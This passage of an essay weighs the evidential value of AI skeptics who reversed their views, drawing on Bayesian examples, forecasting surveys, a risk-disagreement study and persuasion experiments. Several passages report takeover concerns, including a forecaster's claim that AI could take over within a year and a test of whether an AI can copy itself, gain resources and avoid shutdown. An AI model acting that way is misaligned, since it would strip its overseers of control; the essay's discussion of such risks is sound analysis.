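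It doesn't follow that more bias is always better. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, used a simple model based on Calvert's to show where the benefit comes from. In the model, a leader has to decide whether to go ahead with a project. Its value to the leader is the leader's known leaning plus an amount that only the adviser can see. The adviser has a leaning too, and recommends the project whenever its total value to the adviser is positive.

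Suppose the leader's leaning is −2 and the unknown amount is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. Without advice, the leader leaves the project alone and gains nothing. With advice, the average gain depends on the adviser:

| Adviser's leaning | How often the adviser says yes | Leader's gain after a yes | Leader's average gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 (strongly against) | 10% | 7 | 0.7 |
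| −2 (same as the leader) | 40% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0 (neutral) | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| +6 (strongly in favor) | 80% | 0 | 0 |

A yes from an adviser strongly against the project is the best news the leader can get, but it comes so rarely that the leader misses many projects worth doing. The best adviser has the same leaning as the leader, because that adviser says yes in exactly the cases where the leader would say yes with full information.

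By this reasoning, Brooks had chosen a good adviser. He leaned toward thinking AI was limited and thought Hofstadter did too, so Hofstadter's alarm ought to have made him reconsider. It was much less useful to a reader who already thought human-level AI was close, because they would have kept thinking so whatever Hofstadter said.

The argument depends on knowing the adviser's leaning, and Brooks knew Hofstadter's mainly from one essay. Hofstadter doubted that machines would match people soon, but he had feared since the 1990s that they would. His change of mind about timing went against his known opinion, so it deserves the extra weight. His alarm did not go against his leaning in the same way, because he already had that fear.

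### What a reversal costs

Changing one's mind in public is also unpleasant, and philosophers have long treated this as a reason to listen to people who do it. Woodard quotes George Berkeley, who argued in 1732 that the testimony of early converts to Christianity was "so much the stronger" because they had converted in spite of their prejudices. *On the value of changing your mind* (Shields, 2025) focuses on people who lose a great deal by responding to evidence. Shields thinks that such a change is among the best signs that someone cares about the truth, because it comes as close as possible to ruling out other motives.

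Changing one's mind can harm one's reputation. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, revised his views so often that colleagues named a unit of time after him, as in "that's what I thought three or four hilaries ago". Hofstadter's change of mind seems to have harmed his peace of mind more than his reputation. He came to believe something he had hoped was false, so wishful thinking would have pushed him the other way. This makes him close to what philosophers call a reluctant convert, as in *The word of a reluctant convert* (2018).

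However, when someone changes their mind despite having a lot to lose, that is better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy. People have suffered for religions that contradict each other, so many of them must have been sincere and wrong. Nobody seriously doubted that Hofstadter meant what he told Brooks.

What someone sacrifices for a view can also be misleading evidence when they get something in return. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, discusses the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, whom other scientists have heavily criticized for suggesting that an alien craft may have entered the solar system. Loeb may have good evidence and be willing to suffer for it, or he may enjoy the attention. Hofstadter's reversal also brought him attention, because a *New York Times* column discussed his podcast with a family friend within two weeks. But Brooks phoned him,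 and Hofstadter did not have an argument about extinction ready, as someone looking for publicity probably would have.

### The earlier mistake

The most obvious reason to discount skeptics who changed their minds is that they admit they were wrong before. If Hofstadter misjudged AI for forty years, it is fair to ask why anyone should trust his judgment now.

How much a reversal should move a reader depends on how good a judge the skeptic is. Suppose a good judge reverses 40% of the time if human-level AI is near and 5% of the time if it isn't, while a poor judge reverses 20% and 15% of the time. A reader who thinks the skeptic is equally likely to be either gets averages of 30% and 10%, the same as in the first example. But a reversal would raise the probability that human-level AI is near from 10% to 47% if the reader knew the skeptic was a good judge, and only to 13% if the reader knew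 the skeptic was a poor one. In this example, the quality of the skeptic's judgment makes more difference than the reversal itself.

Hofstadter was wrong about machines twice, first on chess and then on translation. Both times he expected them to improve more slowly than they did, and a consistent error is easier to correct for than a random one. If he is still making that error, machines will improve at least as fast as he now expects. But someone who has underestimated machines several times may overcorrect. His forecast was also so vague that it is hard to say what anyone should be correcting.

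In reply to the general worry, Woodard argues that people who change their minds have usually improved in some way. They have spent more time on the question, seriously considered both sides, and often corrected a mistake. Woodard also cites psychological research in which changes of mind tended to fix initial errors. That research mostly concerns quick laboratory decisions with known right answers, whereas nobody can yet check whether Hofstadter's views on the fate of humanity are right.

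Bennington would ask whether a skeptic's change of mind seems to rest on evidence and whether there are signs of bias. He gives the example of Richard Muller, a physicist and former climate skeptic who announced in 2012 that the warming was real and that humans were the main cause. Muller had led a team that reanalyzed the temperature records, so other scientists could examine its work without having to judge his character. Knuth's surprise at the cube problem also rested on work that others could check, unlike Hofstadter's at ChatGPT.

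### One cause, many converts

Within a few months of one another, Hofstadter, Hinton and others announced that they had changed their minds. A reader who treated three such reversals as independent would multiply 3 × 3 × 3 to get a likelihood ratio of 27, and raise a 10% probability to 75%. This is a serious mistake if they all changed their minds for the same reason.

Suppose an impressive chatbot has a 60% chance of appearing if human-level AI is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. Skeptics reverse only if the chatbot appears, and then each independently has a 50% chance of doing so. A single skeptic's chance of reversing is therefore 30% or 10%, as before, and the first reversal raises the reader's probability that human-level AI is near to 25%. The second and third reversals add nothing, because the first already showed that the chatbot exists and impresses people.

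A reader who has used the chatbot can therefore also ignore the converts. They know it exists, so they should have reached 25% before hearing from Hofstadter. Economists who study advice similarly treat some of it as redundant. In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), a leader has to choose between a friendly adviser, who may only repeat what the leader can learn elsewhere, and a more biased adviser who is better informed.

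Hofstadter's reversal could still add evidence if he saw more in the chatbot than other people did. His long study of analogy is a good reason to think he might notice more than an ordinary user would. Suppose that, once the chatbot has appeared, he reverses 60% of the time if human-level AI is near and 40% of the time if it isn't. His reversal then adds a further likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the experienced user's probability that human-level AI is near from 25% to 33%.

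The people involved had also been listening to one another. Hofstadter mentioned Hinton's regrets on the podcast, and Dennett later sided with Hofstadter. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, warns laypeople choosing between rival experts against simply counting heads, because a hundred disciples who repeat whatever their guru says provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that people who aren't independent can still add evidence. Someone who is good at choosing which experts to follow, for example, provides a little evidence by following this one. Dennett had his own reasons for alarm and wasn't merely a disciple, but his agreement with Hofstadter wasn't a new discovery about the machines.

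### Fear as evidence

Fear can be evidence of danger without being an argument that the danger is real, just as a smoke alarm can be evidence of fire without explaining how fires start. How much weight the fear deserves depends on how often such fear occurs when there is no danger.

A program that wrote imitation mazurkas deeply shook Hofstadter in 1995, but it never harmed anyone. So his distress in 2023 is fairly weak evidence of danger, even if he had much better reasons for it by then. Knuth's delight supports this conclusion, because the model that delighted him was far more capable than the one that terrified Hofstadter.

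Brooks ended his column by praising Hofstadter for being "enough of a humanist to be horrified", unlike technologists who seemed oddly calm. That may be a good reason to like Hofstadter, but it is no reason to think he is right, because a person can be horrified by something that isn't going to happen.

### Experts and equals

Most philosophers think people should defer to someone they recognize as clearly better placed to judge. They disagree about how a layperson can recognize such a person when experts contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: how well each side argues, how many other experts agree, what credentials each has, what interests or biases might be at work, and how often each has been right before. For Brooks in 2023, this evidence about Hofstadter was mixed. Hofstadter had excellent credentials on the human mind and no visible interest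 in exaggerating, but a poor record of judging machines, and experts such as Mitchell disagreed with him.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that a layperson, who lacks the experts' training, has little hope of settling an expert dispute directly, but it doubts that trying to rate the experts is a reliable way to reach a better justified opinion. Bennington is more hopeful, and defends the contested claim that a layperson should sometimes follow an expert who changes sides, even against the current consensus.

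AI is an odd subject for this debate because a layperson can test some of the disputed claims at home. Brooks could have typed Hofstadter's sentence about "his" and "her" towels into GPT-4 and read the French, or asked a friend to. In a few minutes with a current model, he could have learned, before Hofstadter told him, that the essay he had taken comfort from was about software five years out of date. But he couldn't have tested whether machines would eclipse humanity. Hofstadter was hardly an expert on that question either, because understanding analogy doesn't make anyone an authority on controlling powerful technology.

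Disagreement between equals is a separate problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study of disagreement "a mere infant" compared with many of its other topics, but the main positions are clear. In a standard example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Nearly everyone agrees that both should become less confident and check. Conciliationists think the same holds for disagreements in general, and some say each side should give the other's opinion as much weight as its own. Defenders of steadfast views reply that disagreement doesn't make good reasoning bad, so a person who has reasoned well from the evidence may stand firm.

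Unlike Brooks and Hofstadter, Mitchell and Hofstadter were more or less equals on this subject. They had worked on the same problems for decades and were looking at the same models. By Woodard's account, Mitchell had a further reason to reconsider, because Hofstadter used to share her doubts. An old opponent may never have understood the case for her side, but that was hardly possible with Hofstadter, who had taught her much of it.

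A conciliationist would have wanted Hofstadter and Mitchell each to move toward the other's view. Mitchell could answer that she had evidence he lacked, since her group had tested GPT-4 on hundreds of puzzles that it could not have memorized. That is a legitimate answer, but it means they were no longer equals in the strict sense, which requires having the same evidence. The sensible next step would have been for Hofstadter to look at the puzzles.

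She could not fairly have answered that his new belief showed his judgment was slipping. Many conciliationists accept the independence principle, which forbids using the disputed conclusion to show that the other person is unreliable. De Cruz, in *Religious conversion, transformative experience, and disagreement*, tests this principle on two atheist philosophers, Miguel and Catherine, who have long regarded each other as equals. When they meet after a year apart, Catherine has become a theist. A conversion can change how a person weighs evidence, so it is hard for Miguel to tell whether she is still his equal, and nearly as hard for Catherine. De Cruz concludes that they should give the most weight to the arguments Catherine can offer.

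The same advice applies to Hofstadter. He argues that a system has some ideas if its symbols track the world, and that argument deserves an answer whoever makes it. His astonishment that a feed-forward network could think should carry less weight, because he had overlooked that the text the network produces is fed back into it as input.

### Was Brooks right?

Brooks responded about as he should have on the question of how soon machines would match people. With the numbers used here, a limitationist who was 90% confident that human-level AI was not near should have dropped to between 75% and 89%, depending on how many skeptics might have made the news and how much the limitationist already knew about the models. A limitationist in that range would still hold the view, but less fervently.

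Brooks made a weaker objection when he told Hofstadter on the phone that the bots were only piggybacking on human thought. Hofstadter probably hadn't forgotten this point, since he had made a very similar complaint in the essay Brooks admired. Brooks also treated the machine's lack of feeling as a reason to think it would not replace people, but a machine can take over someone's work without having feelings.

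Skeptics can change their minds more than once, and readers who rely on them have to keep up. In 2025 Marcus published a letter in which Hofstadter found no genuine thinking in the chatbot texts he had received. A commenter on the letter wrote that the 2023 column had been very unsettling and that the letter was a relief. This is consistent, since anyone who became more inclined to see a mind in the machine because of Hofstadter should become less inclined when he has second thoughts. But the letter was about consciousness, so it gave no reason to be relieved about what the machines could do.

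Brooks stopped being alarmed without waiting for the letter. In *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't*, Brooks (2024) said that AI would never be able to replace us and would "simply be a useful tool". He said that it lacked understanding, self-awareness, emotions and biology, and that it struggled with cause and effect. He had believed nearly all of this before he phoned Hofstadter. New evidence could have justified returning to his old view, but his starting point already included the old arguments, and counting them again is a mistake. He did pass on one forecast that has held up well so far, the investor Peter Thiel's prediction that AI would be worse for math people than for word people.

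## What forecasting records, surveys and persuasion experiments show

Nobody made a list of skeptics before ChatGPT appeared and followed up with all of them afterward. The best substitute is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2022 and again fourteen months later, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. Few of these researchers were famous skeptics, but the surveys included people who hadn't changed their minds as well as those who had.

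### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six AI venues, which drew 2,778 responses. The previous survey, in 2022, drew about 700 responses from researchers who had published at two leading venues. Both asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. In the six years before the 2022 survey, the date had moved by only one year.

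| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines can do every task better | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can take over every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similar (median) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that failure to control AI causes it (median) | 10% | 10% |

Hofstadter therefore revised his estimate in the same direction as people who work on the technology, but by much more, from hundreds of years to perhaps five or twenty. The new date was not startling in itself, since *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already reported a median expert forecast of even odds by 2040 to 2050.

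Oddly, given this shift, the researchers' forecasts for the 32 specific tasks included in both surveys moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 moved later. Perhaps the researchers expected the last steps to go faster than they had previously thought, or perhaps their answers to the question about every task at once partly reflected the mood of 2023.

The exact dates deserve little trust because they depend heavily on how the questions were worded. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the researchers put the second about 70 years after the first. Half of them named the year by which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, and their answers averaged 17 years away. The other half estimated the chance by given years, which put the same event 34 years away. Even 34 years is less than the 37 years that the 2022 survey found with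 both versions combined, so wording alone doesn't explain the movement toward earlier dates.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the results also depend on how the answers are analysed. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts have to fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves. Grace and colleagues averaged them. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, so 2040 becomes the group's even-odds date, although neither researcher gave even odds for that year.

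The medians for extinction did not change. Here too the wording produced a strange result, with a higher median for extinction through failure to control AI than for extinction caused by AI in any way, though the second includes the first. Different researchers answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two medians can't both be right. On a separate question about the long-run effects of such machines, the average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

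The main extinction question had no deadline, so someone who had always expected such machines eventually could bring the date forward without changing their estimate of the risk. Still, the shock of GPT-4 did not frighten the field. As a group, the researchers revised their claims about capability but not about risk, much as Knuth did later.

Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and Grace and colleagues warn that experts in AI research are not experts in forecasting. They also mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers are presumably less suggestible, but their median estimate of 5% may mean little more than that they think the risk is unlikely but wouldn't rule it out.

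AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026 AI produced a computer-checked proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Researchers' opinions about what to do about AI may have changed more than their opinions about extinction. In a 2023 survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys used different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

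### Who forecast the machines best

In the summer and autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. By the time the institute published its first scores, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

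| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Olympiad result came in July 2025. One such surprise proves little, because a forecaster who gives an event a 2.3% chance has allowed that it might happen, but all four surprises were in the same direction.

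The superforecasters' excessive pessimism was fairly specific to AI. They were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to capture about thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. The experts were even further off on both. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

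More recent forecasts repeat the pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed the previous 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies had been mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

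Todd was wrong in the same direction. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027. (One person who did foresee the mathematics was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, in July 2025. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".)

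Part of Todd's explanation is that people misread early scores. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Suppose a model's score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. After one year it is 8%, which looks like a failure. After two years it is 32%, and six months later it is 64%. Someone who expected the second year to add six points, as the first did, would have predicted 14% after two years. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but that forecast would already be far too low by then.

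Todd was scoring his own predictions and had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he had some incentive to conclude that the optimists did well. However, he reports the predictions he got wrong, and the panel had recorded its forecasts in advance.

Forecasters underestimated how capable AI would become, but they were about right about its effect on the economy. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effects on total output or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

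This record supports the people who revised their capability claims after GPT-4. In 2023 it was reasonable to think that machines would improve much faster than most informed people expected, and they did. Hofstadter's "very soon" was vague, but it fit the next three years better than his "still extremely far away" of 2018. Williams also thinks the record on capabilities favors the people most worried about AI over many of their critics. He thinks the direction of change is no longer in serious dispute, and that the best remaining doubts are about how fast and how far the changes will go.

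The forecasting record can't yet show whose estimates of AI risk are better. Nobody can yet score a 5% forecast that AI will cause extinction by 2100 against a 0.1% forecast. The tournament could have provided indirect evidence if the most accurate forecasters on short-term questions had shared a view of the long-term danger, but they didn't. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of existential risk.

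### The shortened timelines of November 2026

One well-known forecast did overestimate the pace of AI progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numbers in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that real progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

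The group's own forecasts then moved closer again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, still gave only even odds that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

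Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of the forecasters thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They put the chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They had changed their minds because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results can speed it up further. METR's estimate of the pace is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

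Others shifted their views at the same time, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their statements in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

Many of these people were reacting to one report, so their announcements are far from independent. They also weren't skeptics. The AI Futures Project had always expected superintelligence to arrive early. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that anyone who had listened to the companies should have shifted much of the way months earlier.

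Most of these are again capability claims, which will soon prove right or wrong. By the end of 2027, everyone will know whether AI has replaced the best human AI researchers. Christiano's is a risk claim, and unusually, it has a date. But a year without a takeover would not refute someone who said only that a takeover was possible.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, while GPT-4 was still new. The study brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. Eleven were skeptical of the risk, nine of them superforecasters and two experts. The other eleven were worried experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. All 22 forecast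 the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing to each other and talking on video calls. They also had to look for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 or so would change people's minds the most. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

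Hardly anyone switched sides. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, still more than 160 times as high. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, the model that had terrified Hofstadter.

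Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with an opponent on a joint study whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and the rest said it was complicated.

The skeptics and the worried participants could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they disagreed so sharply about whether AI would destroy humanity. Different expectations about AI's abilities don't explain it either. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

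The skeptics and the worried group disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond people in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and whether society would respond in time. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. Their forecasts of harm over the next thousand years were much closer. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as halving the population or making life miserable, and the median worried participant gave 40%.

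The two groups' answers reflected different ideas of what is normal. The skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, while the skeptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated.

That made one crux useful to both sides. The crux was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, and its absence would reassure the others. But on average the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Many familiar topics of debate, including progress in most AI abilities, mattered even less. A skeptic of this kind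 could have kept an estimate of 0.12% even if every result in the tournament's table had come true.

Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because participants would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information. Brooks treated Hofstadter's change of mind in much the same way.

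The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is or how most people would respond to eight weeks of argument. It is good evidence that capable people on both sides of the debate over AI risk can understand the other side's case without being persuaded by it.

### Do converts persuade?

Psychologists have tested whether a convert is more convincing than someone who held the same view all along. In *The convert as a credible communicator* (Levine and Valle, 1975), each participant received a message against alcohol from either a lifelong teetotaler or a former alcoholic. The former alcoholic spoke in either the first or the third person, and had once drunk either about as much as the participant did now or far more.

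Participants rated the former alcoholic and the message more favorably than the teetotaler and his message in all four versions, even when the wording was identical. They preferred "I" to the third person, and the extreme drinker to the moderate one. Some of the former alcoholic's advantage may come from knowing more about drinking than a teetotaler does, rather than from having changed sides. The researchers measured how persuasive people found the message, not whether anyone drank less.

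Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019), used a real convert. Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, had campaigned against genetically modified crops and then announced in a 2013 speech that he had been wrong. The researchers cut the speech into three videos and showed one to each of 727 American adults:

- In the first, which lasted 90 seconds, Lynas only listed the benefits of the crops.
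- In the second, of about the same length, he went through his old objections, called them myths and gave his new views.
- In the third, of just over three minutes, he also explained how he had changed his mind. He had noticed that he trusted science on climate change but not on crops, and had gone back to read the research.

Viewers of either conversion video rated the arguments about 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale, and people who found the arguments stronger also viewed the crops more favorably. From these two links, the researchers estimated that the conversion improved attitudes by about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. They found no significant effect apart from this route. Lynas's credibility contributed almost nothing, which was a surprise because the usual explanation is that people trust someone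 who loses something by changing sides.

The evidence doesn't fully support the announcement by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where the study began, that the conversion message was more effective than a straightforward argument. The researchers asked about attitudes before they asked about the arguments, so people who already liked the crops may have rated the arguments highly for that reason. The conversion videos also answered common objections, which the first video didn't. No video showed someone who had always supported the crops answering the same objections, so the benefit may have come from the answers rather than from the conversion.

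The finding about credibility is also uncertain, because 54% of the people who saw the plain video said that Lynas had changed his mind, although he didn't mention it. If they believed he had, the comparison would have missed part of the conversion's effect.

### Persuasion and evidence

The experiments measured only whether messages changed people's minds. A persuasive message is good evidence only if it would have been much less likely to exist had its conclusion been false. Lyons and colleagues note that people could use conversion stories just as well to mislead the public about science. A former vaccine supporter who now campaigns against vaccines has the same kind of story as Lynas, and may tell it more persuasively.

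The experiments show that a message's persuasiveness can differ widely from its value as evidence. The former alcoholic's message became more persuasive when it switched from the third person to "I", although it contained no new fact about alcohol. Viewers rated Lynas's arguments no more highly when he explained why he had changed his mind, although that explanation should matter a good deal to someone weighing his testimony. A person who went back and read the research is a better guide than one who was tired of arguing with farmers.

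Good evidence can also fail to persuade people. The tournament's scores are good evidence about who understood AI progress, but few people will change their minds over a table of probabilities. Knuth's proof about routes through a cube is as reliable as evidence gets, but most readers would stop reading on the first page.

Hofstadter's interviews have nearly everything that made the former alcoholic convincing. He spoke in the first person about giving up a view he had held for decades and moving almost to the opposite extreme, which helps explain why so many people passed his words on. The interviews would have been just as convincing if GPT-4 had turned out to be the last big improvement in language models.
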